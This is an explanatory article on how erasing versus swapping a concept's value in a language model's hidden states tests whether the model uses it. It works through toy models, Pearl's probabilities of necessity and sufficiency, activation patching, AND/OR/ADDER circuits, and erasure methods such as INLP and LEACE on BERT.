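# Erasing a concept versus swapping its value: what each shows about whether a language model relies on it

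## What does it mean to erase a concept from a model, and what does it mean to swap its value?

Concept erasure and concept swapping are two ways to test whether a language model relies on some property of its input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In both, a researcher pauses the model partway through processing a sentence, changes the numbers it has computed, and lets it finish. Erasure removes the property's value without replacing it, and the researcher checks whether the model's answers get worse. Swapping replaces the value with a different one, for example changing singular to plural, and the researcher checks whether the answer changes to match. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, removal tests whether behaviour depends on the information, while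 copying in a value from another input tests whether that information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

Much of the work on these methods uses English subject-verb agreement, because the correct verb form depends on a single fact, whether the subject is singular or plural. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model has to fill in the word at [MASK]. "Opens" is correct and "open" is not, because the subject, "boy", is singular. The plural noun "keys" is closer to the gap, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get this sentence wrong. Most of the early experiments used BERT, an older language model trained to guess masked words.

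### Hidden states and probes

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, a second step transforms each token's list on its own, and the model adds the result of each step to that list. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state, written $h$ below. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the gap into a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

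The hidden state at the gap contains nothing about the boy at first, because the model gives every gap the same initial list. Information about him has to come from elsewhere in the sentence. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) measured this in BERT. They could recover no information about the verb's number from the gap before the first layer, but nearly all of it by the middle layers.

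They used a probe, a classifier trained to predict a concept's value from hidden states. A concept here is any property of the input that takes values, such as grammatical number, which can be singular or plural. To build a probe for number, a researcher runs the model on many sentences whose subject number is known, saves the hidden states, and fits the classifier to them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, $w^\top h + b$, and predicts "plural" when the sum is positive and "singular" when it is negative. The hidden states for which the sum is zero form the probe's decision boundary. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and all the edits below use that direction.

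### Encoded is not the same as used

If a probe predicts grammatical number accurately on new sentences, the hidden state encodes number, in the sense that number can be read from it. The probe's accuracy does not support the further claim that the model uses number to choose its verb. Barez and colleagues list several ways this inference can fail. The information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. The probe may have picked up something that correlates with the concept, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can also do well by fitting noise.

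Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a case of the first kind, or something close to it. Linear probes on BERT's hidden states identified where phrases begin with 85% accuracy and where they end with 83%, compared with about 59% for always giving the more common answer. The researchers then removed this information from the hidden states just before the model's word-prediction step. Word-prediction accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2% in one case and 94.3% in the other. When they masked the word that the model had to predict, accuracy fell by roughly one point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier and no longer need them at this stage, so the result does not show that phrase boundaries never matter to the model.

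The same thing happens with grammatical number. Lasri and colleagues could read a noun's number from its hidden state at every layer of BERT, but erasing number at the subject noun harmed agreement only up to layer 8. Erasing it at the gap harmed agreement only after layer 9. The model probably passes number from the noun to the gap over the first eight layers, then stops using the copy at the noun. A probe on the noun cannot detect this change, because its accuracy stays near the maximum throughout. An experiment can therefore only show whether the model uses number at a given site, meaning a particular token at a particular layer.

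Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, write that perhaps the most important concern about probing is this gap between what someone can predict from a representation and what the model does with it. To address it, they describe changing the representation that the probe has found and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

### Three edits in one notation

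To change only the concept, a researcher needs to specify which part of the hidden state carries it. Researchers usually choose a concept subspace, the set of directions assumed to carry the concept. A linear probe supplies one such direction, and researchers can find more by removing it and training further probes on what remains. They can also train the subspace itself until swapping its contents between sentences has the intended effect, as in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

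Let $P$ be the projection onto this subspace. Then any hidden state splits into two parts:

$$h = Ph + (I-P)h$$

The first part, $Ph$, is what the hidden state contains along the concept directions. The second is everything else: which verb would make sense here, what tense the sentence is in, and so on. With a single direction $w$, the concept part is

$$Ph = \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

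In a real model, $w$ usually has nonzero components in many of the 768 entries, so no single entry represents grammatical number by itself. All three edits leave $(I-P)h$ unchanged and differ only in what they do to $Ph$.

**Erasure** replaces $Ph$ by its average over many sentences. If $\bar h$ is the average hidden state, the edited state is

$$h_{\text{erased}} = (I-P)h + P\bar h$$

Every sentence now has the same concept part, so that part no longer distinguishes singular from plural. A simpler version, given by Barez and colleagues, replaces $Ph$ with zero. The two versions are the same when the average is zero; otherwise, the average is safer. Davies and Khakzar explain why for the case of switching off whole components of a network. Later components may depend on the usual output as a constant offset, and setting it to zero disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the question. The erasure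 method in *LEACE* (2023) includes a constant shift that keeps the average hidden state unchanged.

**An interchange intervention** needs two runs of the model. The base is the run that the researcher edits, and the source is a run on another sentence, from which the researcher copies the concept part:

$$h_{\text{interchange}} = (I-P)h_{\text{base}} + Ph_{\text{source}}$$

For example, the base could be "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door" and the source "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door". Copying activations from one run into another is called activation patching. An interchange intervention on a subspace is a narrow form of activation patching, since it leaves most of the base's hidden state unchanged.

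**A mirror edit** does without the second sentence and flips the sign of the concept part:

$$h_{\text{mirror}} = (I-P)h - Ph$$

Geometrically, this reflects the hidden state across the probe's decision boundary if the boundary passes through the origin. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced the technique as AlterRep. Its version uses eight directions at once and also enlarges the flipped part.

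Interchange interventions and mirror edits are both swaps, because they give the hidden state a definite new value of the concept. Canby and colleagues distinguish swaps from erasure using notation from causal inference, where "do" means setting a variable directly. They write erasing a concept $Z$ as $do(Z=0)$, where 0 means "no value", and swapping its value as $do(Z=z')$, where $z'$ is any value other than the actual one. After either edit, the researcher feeds the altered state into the next layer and the model runs as normal.

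Erasing and swapping both assume that the concept lies along straight directions in the hidden state. If later layers read number from a more complicated pattern, removing or flipping $Ph$ could leave that pattern partly intact. So when editing a feature changes behaviour, Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the feature matters, but they are more cautious when behaviour stays the same.

### A toy model with numbers

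Suppose the hidden state at the gap consists of two numbers, $u$ and $v$. The first carries grammatical number: $u = +2$ if the subject is plural and $u = -2$ if it is singular. The second carries everything else, which here is which verb fits the sentence. The concept subspace is the $u$ axis. The model chooses between the plural and singular forms of the verb using the score $s = 1.5u$, where a positive score favours the plural. The probability of the plural form is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. This compares only the two forms and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which is also how Ravfogel and colleagues measure errors in BERT.

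Suppose the model's hidden state for "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door" is $(2, 5)$, where $v = 5$ stands for the verb "open". The score is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$, so the model gives "open" a probability of 0.95 and "opens" 0.05.

Erasure replaces $u$ with its average over equally many singular and plural sentences, which is 0. The state becomes $(0, 5)$, the score becomes 0, and each form gets a probability of 0.5.

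For the interchange intervention, the source is a quite different sentence, "The dog by the gates [MASK] at strangers", with hidden state $(-2, 1)$. Copying only its $u$ into the base gives $(-2, 5)$. The score is now $-3$, and the model predicts "opens" with probability 0.95. Because $v$ still comes from the base, the model does not predict "barks". The mirror edit reaches the same state by changing $u$ directly from $+2$ to $-2$.

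| Edit | $u$ | Score | Probability of "open" | Probability of "opens" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Interchange, singular source | −2 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Mirror edit | −2 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The two swaps agree here only because the singular and plural values are equally far from zero. Suppose the model had represented the subject's number only weakly in the source sentence, with $u = -0.5$. The interchange inserts the value that the model computed there, so it would give a score of $-0.75$ and leave "open" with probability 0.32. The mirror edit would still give "open" a probability of 0.05, because it constructs its own value, as strong as the one it replaces.

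The probability of 0.5 after erasure also depends on which sentences are averaged. If three quarters of them had singular subjects, the average of $u$ would be $-1$, the score would be $-1.5$, and the probability of "open" would be 0.18. An edit meant to remove grammatical number would then push the model towards the singular.

The toy model also shows that a model can encode a concept without using it. If we change the weight on $u$ from 1.5 to 0, a probe trained on the hidden states is exactly as accurate as before, because it uses $u$ but not the weight. However, the edits no longer change the score.

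In the example with a weight of 1.5, if the model uses $u$, erasing it should remove the right answer's advantage and lower its probability from 0.95 to 0.5. But other kinds of damage could do the same. An edit that scrambled the hidden state enough to make the model indifferent between the two forms would also give 0.5, whether or not the model had been using number. Elazar and colleagues guard against this by removing the same number of random directions and checking that it does less harm. Swapping tests a more specific prediction, that "opens" will replace "open" and that "open" will replace "opens" when the researcher runs the edit on a singular sentence. General damage would not be expected to reverse the answer so consistently.

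Canby and colleagues build this asymmetry into their standard for a perfect edit. They run a separate probe on the edited hidden state, which should spread its probability evenly over the possible values after a perfect erasure and put all of it on the new value after a perfect swap. Ravfogel and colleagues apply a similar standard to the model's behaviour. They change whether BERT's hidden state marks a verb as inside or outside a relative clause. In English, that position determines which of two nouns the verb should agree with, so the swap should change the verb in a known direction if the nouns differ in number and change nothing if they have the same number.

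## Does erasure really test necessity, and patching sufficiency?

Whether an experiment bears on necessity or sufficiency depends on what the researcher looks for after editing a hidden state. They can look for a behaviour that breaks, which bears on necessity, or for one that appears, which bears on sufficiency. This choice is separate from whether to erase the concept's value or patch in another. Researchers usually treat erasure as a test of necessity and patching as a test of sufficiency, as Barez and colleagues do in their survey, but this is only partly right because the two choices don't have to go together.

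Patching alone can test both necessity and sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start from two prompts: a clean one, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted one, which differs in some key fact so that the model does something else. In noising, the researcher copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to see which ones break the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to see which ones restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of which activations were necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of which were sufficient to restore it.

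Interchange interventions can test both necessity and sufficiency. Suppose the clean prompt is "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door" and the corrupted prompt has "boy" instead of "boys". If copying the singular value into the clean run stops the model from predicting "open", then the plural value was necessary for that prediction at that site. If copying the plural value into the corrupted run makes the model predict "open", then the plural value was sufficient.

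| | Look for behaviour that breaks (necessity) | Look for behaviour that appears or survives (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| **Put in no value** | Erase the concept at the site and see whether "open" loses its lead | Erase everything outside the site or circuit and see whether "open" survives |
| **Put in another value** | Noising: copy the singular value into the plural run and see whether "open" goes | Denoising: copy the plural value into the singular run and see whether "open" appears |

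The top right cell, the least familiar, comes from the study of circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out a task. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual check, which is to ablate every connection outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. Ablating means knocking out activations, and erasure is ablation aimed at one concept. This check is much stricter than denoising, which leaves the rest of the base run in place. If a researcher erased everything except grammatical number, the model would have nothing to indicate that the verb should be "open" and not "sing". So the check makes sense for a whole circuit, but not for a single concept.

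The same independence holds for edits to the input. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) scored individual words in sentences such as "I hate women" for classifiers that detect hate speech. To measure necessity, they replaced the word, often along with others, and counted how often the verdict changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept the word, replaced others, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. For a good classifier, "women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful. They replaced words for both scores and never deleted any. Deleting words can make text so unlike normal text that the verdict changes for that reason alone.

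A single patching run can provide evidence of both necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a researcher copies the singular value into the plural sentence and the model switches from "open" to "opens". This is evidence that the plural was necessary for "open" and that the singular was sufficient for "opens". The toy model compares only these two verb forms, so it can't lose "open" without gaining "opens". Over the whole vocabulary, an unrelated word could replace "open". The plural would then have been necessary for "open", but the singular would not have been sufficient for "opens".

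Heimersheim and Nanda generally favour scoring results by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers, but they warn that in a denoising test it can rise merely because an edit damages the model. In the toy model, a singular sentence scores −3, and a fully successful denoising would bring the score to +3. Erasing grammatical number brings it to 0, which looks like half a recovery, although nobody has put a plural value in. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the scores of the individual answers as well as the gap.

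### Pearl's three probabilities

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave necessity and sufficiency exact definitions, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set out for a cause $X$ and an effect $Y$ with two values each. Write $x$ and $x'$ for the two values of the cause, and $y$ and $y'$ for the two values of the effect. The expression $y_x$ means that $y$ would occur if something set $X$ to $x$. The probability of necessity (PN), the probability of sufficiency (PS) and the probability of both together (PNS) are then

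$$\mathrm{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(y_x,\ y'_{x'})$$

Let $x$ be a plural value at some site in the model and $x'$ a singular one. Let $y$ mean that the model prefers "open", and $y'$ that it prefers "opens". The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that a singular value would have produced "opens" in sentences where the value was plural and the model preferred "open". The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that a plural value would have produced "open" in sentences where the value was singular and the model preferred "opens". The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all sentences in which a plural value would produce "open" and a singular value would produce "opens".

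Tian and Pearl give a formula that connects them:

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(x,y)\cdot \mathrm{PN} + P(x',y')\cdot \mathrm{PS}$$

To see why, take a sentence for which the model would output "open" if the value were plural and "opens" if it were singular. If the actual value is plural, the model must have output "open", so the sentence belongs to the group that PN describes. If the actual value is singular, the model must have output "opens", so the sentence belongs to the group that PS describes. Sentences the model got wrong cannot contribute, because their answers already fail to match the value.

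Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 100 sentences, 40 have a plural value and the answer "open", 50 have a singular value and the answer "opens", and the model gets the other 10 wrong. Swapping the value to singular changes the answer on 30 of the 40 plural sentences, so PN is 0.75. Swapping it to plural changes the answer on 10 of the 50 singular sentences, so PS is 0.2. Then

$$\mathrm{PNS} = 0.4 \cdot 0.75 + 0.5 \cdot 0.2 = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$$

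Of the 100 sentences, 40 changed. A researcher who had only swapped plural to singular would have reported a 75% success rate and missed how rarely swapping singular to plural works.

Swaps can therefore estimate either PN or PS, depending on which sentences the researcher starts from. With two values and two answers, the distinction is partly a matter of labels, because the probability that the plural is necessary for "open" equals the probability that the singular is sufficient for "opens".

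Erasure fits these definitions poorly, because it sets the concept to neither $x$ nor $x'$. In Tian and Pearl's medical examples, the cause is exposure to something harmful, and its absence is an ordinary value, since a person can simply not be exposed. Grammatical number has no natural absence of this kind. "Without the plural" could mean "with the singular", which PN requires, or "with no number at all", which erasure is meant to produce.

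One way to include erasure in these definitions is to treat "erased" as a third value. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2022) extends the definitions to causes with any number of values, such as a choice between surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. If $e$ stands for "erased", an erasure experiment on plural sentences estimates $P(y'_e \mid x, y)$, which is well defined and has the same form as PN but is a different quantity. Some patients do choose each of the treatments, but no ordinary sentence has an erased grammatical number, so this value occurs only in the experiment.

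The two quantities can differ greatly. On the plural sentence in the toy model, the probability of "open" is 0.05 after a swap, but 0.82 after erasure with an average taken over sentences that are three-quarters plural. The second figure is higher because an unbalanced average is closer to the more common value. If necessity means that the intervention makes "open" less likely than "opens", the plural value passes the test with a swap but fails it with this erasure.

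### AND and OR circuits

We would expect a high PN and a low PS, as in the invented example, if the model outputs "open" only when two sites both carry the plural. Changing one site to singular is then enough to break the answer, but changing only one to plural does not produce it.

Heimersheim and Nanda work through this case and its opposite. They imagine three components inside a larger network, where A and B feed into C, and only C feeds the output. In the AND circuit, C switches on when A and B are both on. In the OR circuit, it switches on when at least one of them is on. The clean prompt turns both A and B on, and the corrupted prompt turns both off.

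| Component copied | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | Breaks | No effect | No effect | Restores |
| C | Breaks | Restores | Breaks | Restores |

In the AND circuit, noising reveals all three components but denoising reveals only C, because restoring just A or just B leaves the other corrupted. In the OR circuit, denoising reveals all three but noising reveals only C, because when just A or just B is corrupted, the other keeps C on.

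The published entry on noising in the OR circuit contains wording errors. The phrase "only denoising C restores the output" should be "only noising C breaks the output", and "Denoising found only one of the circuit components" should begin with "Noising". Noising starts from the clean run, where there is nothing to restore, and the text then recommends denoising for OR circuits because it finds every component. The wording looks like a leftover from the AND case.

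In Pearl's terms, component A has a PN of 1 and a PS of 0 in the AND circuit, and a PN of 0 and a PS of 1 in the OR circuit. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts, PNS is 0.5 in both, so a researcher who reports only PNS can't tell the two circuits apart.

Heimersheim and Nanda's other example is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, which moves information between tokens, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the score for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the initial representations of both words are all necessary. Denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient.

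In the denoising experiment, the neuron computed the copied value during the clean run, after receiving the right input from the head. The value therefore depends on the earlier parts of the model, and the result doesn't show that only the neuron matters. The same applies to grammatical number. If inserting a plural value at the gap late in the model produces "open", that value is sufficient there, but the model may still have needed the noun's hidden state to compute it.

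A noising result also depends on the corrupted prompt. If the prompts differ only in "boys" and "boy", noising can show that the model needed the plural rather than the singular. It can't reveal components that do the same thing in both runs, such as those that register that a verb should come next. Ablating a whole component affects all its functions at once, which is a major reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching.

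### Effects that add up

Many components in real models behave like neither AND nor OR. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own share. They illustrate the three with a tiny network. Two attention heads each output a fixed number, and the sum $s$ goes through a function built from ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

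- AND: both heads output 1, and the result is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$. It is 1 with both heads on and 0 otherwise.
- OR: both heads output 1, and the result is $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)$. It is 0 with both heads off and 1 otherwise.
- ADDER: the heads output 1 and 1.5, and the result is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$. It is 2.5 with both on, 1.5 or 1 with one on, and 0 with neither.

In the ADDER, turning the first head off lowers the result from 2.5 to 1.5, and turning it on when both heads are off raises the result from 0 to 1. Both noising and denoising therefore detect this head. Chen and colleagues use these differences between gates to sort the connections in a circuit. Connections that only noising detects belong to AND gates, those that only denoising detects belong to OR gates, and those that both methods detect belong to ADDER gates.

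They tested the rule on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output changed. Removing two connections into an AND gate had about the same effect as removing one, while removing two into an ADDER gate had a considerably larger effect. Removing one connection into an OR gate had little effect, but this is weak support because connections get the OR label when noising them one at a time has no clear effect. Comparing one removal with two gives better evidence, because the labels come from tests on single connections.

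Chen and colleagues also matched components to the roles that earlier research had given them in this task. AND gates typically combined components with different roles, while OR gates almost always combined components with the same role, as one would expect of backups.

The counts of each type are less informative. One search method found similar numbers of all three types, while another found many more ADDER connections, so the proportions partly reflect the method. The sorting also depends on noising and denoising being equally strict. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections are mislabeled as AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the two sets about the same size. They acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR (one input or the other but not both), which the rule can't identify.

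They then compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits found by both noising and denoising. In one of their three tasks, which depends on grammatical number, the model should continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves", and the corrupted prompt has "girl" and "herself". In all three tasks, removing the combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing a noising-only circuit with the same number of connections. The noising-only circuits had evidently left out parts of the model that could keep the behaviour going.

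"Necessary" and "sufficient" are also harder to apply to ADDER gates. If several sites each contribute a little evidence that the subject is plural, removing one may lower the score for "open" without changing the answer. Whether that site counts as necessary then depends on how large a drop the researcher requires. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes-or-no measures can make one contributor look decisive merely because it pushed the model over a threshold. They recommend continuous measures for exploratory work.

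### Does necessity need counterfactual evidence?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often make stronger causal claims than their experiments support. They use the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation: association (do A and B occur together?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as claiming a higher rung than the method reached. This figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which they note researchers may use only by convention.

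One of their case studies has the title "Sufficient ≠ Necessary". A researcher patches a set of components $S$, sees the behaviour change, and concludes that $S$ is the mechanism behind it. According to Joshi and colleagues, the experiment establishes only an average effect over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S), x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $h_S$ is the activation of those components and $\tilde h_S$ is the value that the researcher puts in. Joshi and colleagues take this as evidence of sufficiency, on the second rung. Necessity, they argue, is a claim about a particular prompt $x_0$ and belongs on the third:

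$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

They are right that sufficiency doesn't imply necessity. In an OR circuit, patching A into a corrupted run restores the behaviour, but the model still produces the behaviour without A when B is on. They are also right that neither result would show that $S$ is the only mechanism.

However, their two formulas keep the usual pairing of patching with sufficiency and setting to zero with necessity. The patching formula is also a weak notion of sufficiency, because it requires only that the average output changes. That could happen because the new answer appeared or because the old one broke. An average can also miss a large effect. If a researcher applies the mirror edit to equally many singular and plural sentences in the toy model, the probability of "open" before the edit is 0.95 on half of them and 0.05 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. The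 edit swaps these probabilities, so the average is still 0.5 even though every answer has reversed.

It is also unclear why necessity should be on a higher rung than sufficiency. In Tian and Pearl's definitions, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are both counterfactual. Each concerns what would have happened under different conditions, given what actually happened.

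In medicine, this makes both of them hard to measure. A patient who took a drug can't go back and not take it, so researchers have to compare averages over different groups, which usually only narrows the answer to a range. The earlier example with 100 sentences shows this. Suppose that on the 10 sentences the model got wrong, it would say the same thing whatever the value, "open" on 5 and "opens" on 5. The model would then say "open" on 55 sentences if they were all given a plural value, and on 15 if they were all given a singular value. From those two averages alone, Tian and Pearl's bounds put PNS between 0.40 and 0.55.

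A language model doesn't have this problem, because a researcher can run it on a prompt, record everything, and run it again on the same prompt with one value changed. If the model chooses words at random, the researcher can compare the probabilities directly. Counting the sentences whose answers follow the value both ways gives exactly 0.40. Tian and Pearl interpret a counterfactual as deleting the equation that normally determines $X$, setting $X$ to the chosen value, and solving the rest of the model, which is what editing a hidden state does. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that researchers can measure and change every variable in a neural network precisely, unlike in weather, brains or economies.

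A researcher can compute the counterfactual in the second formula. The difficulty is deciding which counterfactual to compute, and Joshi and colleagues recognise part of this when they write that necessity requires specifying what is held fixed. Suppose a researcher changes number to singular at the gap in layer 6 of BERT. The subject noun still carries the plural, and layers 7 and 8 may copy it to the gap again. If they do, BERT still predicts "open", and number at the gap looks unnecessary. If the researcher also changes the noun's hidden state, BERT may stop predicting "open". Both runs test what would happen if number had been singular at the gap, but the first keeps the noun plural and the second changes it to match. Path patching, in which an edit reaches only one chosen later component, tests a third version of the counterfactual.

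The researcher also has to show that the edit matches the concept. Rerunning the model shows exactly what happens when the particular numbers in the formula are set to zero. But no amount of rerunning can show that zero means "no grammatical number", or that the edit left the tense and the choice of verb alone. Showing either requires separate evidence about what the edit changed.

### Whether a concept is used, and how

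Causal abstraction, a framework from Geiger and colleagues, offers another way to see what erasure leaves out. A researcher proposes a simple causal model of what the network does, then checks whether interventions on the simple model have the same results as matching ones on the network. If they do, the simple model is a faithful summary of the network.

For an erasure experiment, the simple model needs only three variables. $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the output, and $Z$ records whether the researcher has erased the concept (1) or not (0). Both $X$ and $Z$ affect $Y$:

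$$Y = \begin{cases} A_C(X) & \text{if } Z = 1 \text{ and the input depends on the concept} \\ \text{the network's usual output} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $A_C$ describes the behaviour the researcher expects from a network without the concept. For grammatical number, this could mean choosing between "open" and "opens" at chance. The erasure succeeds if the network's behaviour changes in this way and otherwise stays the same.

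$Z$ distinguishes only "erased" from "not erased", and none of the three variables takes the values singular and plural. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can help determine whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference. In the first, the site at the gap carries the subject's number, and the model gives the verb the same number. In the second, the site carries only whether the subject and the nearest noun have the same number. The model gives the verb the nearest noun's number if they match and the opposite number if they don't. Both models always choose the right verb before erasure and fall to chance after it.

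A swap can show whether a site carries the subject's number or only whether the two nouns match in number. Take "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door" as the base and "The boy by the gate [MASK] at strangers" as the source. If the site carries the subject's number, the swap inserts "singular" and the answer changes from "open" to "opens". If it carries only whether the nouns match, the swap replaces "same" with "same" and the answer stays "open". The source has to be well chosen, though. With "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door" as the source, the answer would change to "opens" either way, so the swap would be no better than erasure at showing which the site carries.

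## What has erasing concepts shown about language models?

Erasing a word's part of speech from its hidden states harms BERT's ability to predict words more than removing the same number of random directions does. The size of the harm depends on the erasing method. Erasing grammatical relations with an early method cut accuracy from 94% to below 10%, while a later, more precise method cut it only to 87%.

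### Three erasers

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that Elazar and colleagues used, works in rounds. A researcher trains a linear probe to predict the concept, removes the probe's direction from every hidden state, and trains a new probe on what is left. The rounds continue until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common value. If the concept has many values, the probe has a direction for each, so each round removes many directions.

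Mean projection takes only one round and doesn't need a probe. For each value of the concept, the researcher averages the hidden states with that value and subtracts the average of all the other hidden states. This gives one direction per value, and the researcher removes all the directions together.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest edit that stops every linear probe from working:

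$$h_{\text{erased}} = h - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{hz}} W (h - \bar h)$$

Here $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance between the hidden state and the concept's labels. The formula subtracts the average hidden state $\bar h$, and $W$ rescales the result so that it varies equally in all directions. $P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}$ then picks out the part that covaries with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Finally, the formula subtracts that part from the original state.

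A variation on the toy model shows how the three differ. Suppose the second number, $v$, is 1 for one verb and −1 for another. The first number, $u$, is now $v + 2$ for a plural subject and $v - 2$ for a singular one. So $u$ mostly encodes grammatical number but also depends a little on the verb.

| Hidden state $(u, v)$ | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
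| Plural (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Plural (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Singular (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Singular (−3, −1) | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The best first probe for INLP uses $u - v$, which is 2 for both plural states and −2 for both singular ones. Removing that direction stops the probe from working, but the plural and singular averages still differ, so a second probe can tell them apart. The second round removes everything that is left, including the verb. Mean projection sets $u$ to zero, because the two averages differ only in $u$. LEACE removes only the 2 or −2 from $u$ and keeps the part that goes with the verb. The average squared change is 6 for INLP, 5 for mean projection and 4 for LEACE.

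*LEACE* proves that a linear probe can do no better than ignoring the hidden state exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept. The proof covers all convex losses, including the usual ones for training probes. With such a loss, a linear probe never does better than it would if each hidden state were replaced by the average for its concept value. If those averages are equal, the probe can't use them to tell the values apart. Mean projection also makes the averages equal, so it has the same guarantee.

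LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose $u$ is 0 for singular subjects and either 2 or −2, equally often, for plural ones. The average of $u$ is 0 for both groups, so LEACE changes nothing, yet a probe that uses the absolute value of $u$ can always tell singular from plural. Methods such as *MANCE* (2026) add nonlinear probes on top of LEACE, but *LEACE* conjectures that no eraser can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the eraser's designer knows in detail how the data were generated.

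### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues erased properties from a model's representations and observed its behaviour, a method they named amnesic probing. They erased six properties from BERT just before the word-prediction step. Three were dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object), fine-grained part of speech (45 labels) and coarse part of speech (12 labels). The others were named-entity labels (which mark names of people, places and so on), phrase starts and phrase ends. BERT's accuracy before erasure was 94% in the main experiment because its input included the word it had to output.

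| Property erased | Directions removed | Accuracy before (%) | After erasure | After random removal | Erased, then labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
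| Phrase ends | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The last two columns are the controls. In one, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as in the erasure. If this does as much harm as the erasure, they conclude that there is no evidence the model uses the property. In the other, they attached 32 numbers encoding the correct label to each erased hidden state and trained a new output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the label is enough to explain the damage.

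Coarse part of speech passes both controls. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4, and giving the model the labels again restored accuracy in full. The result for dependency labels is much weaker than the fall to 7% suggests, because removing random directions lowered accuracy to 12%, and giving the model the labels again restored it only to 74%. When the researchers masked the target word, erasing dependency labels and removing random directions both left accuracy at 4.67%. By their own rule, that experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

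In the control with labels, a full recovery should reach about 97% or 98% accuracy, above the original 94.1%, because adding labels to intact hidden states raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Fine-grained part of speech reached 92.7%, which is close to the original accuracy but short of a full recovery.

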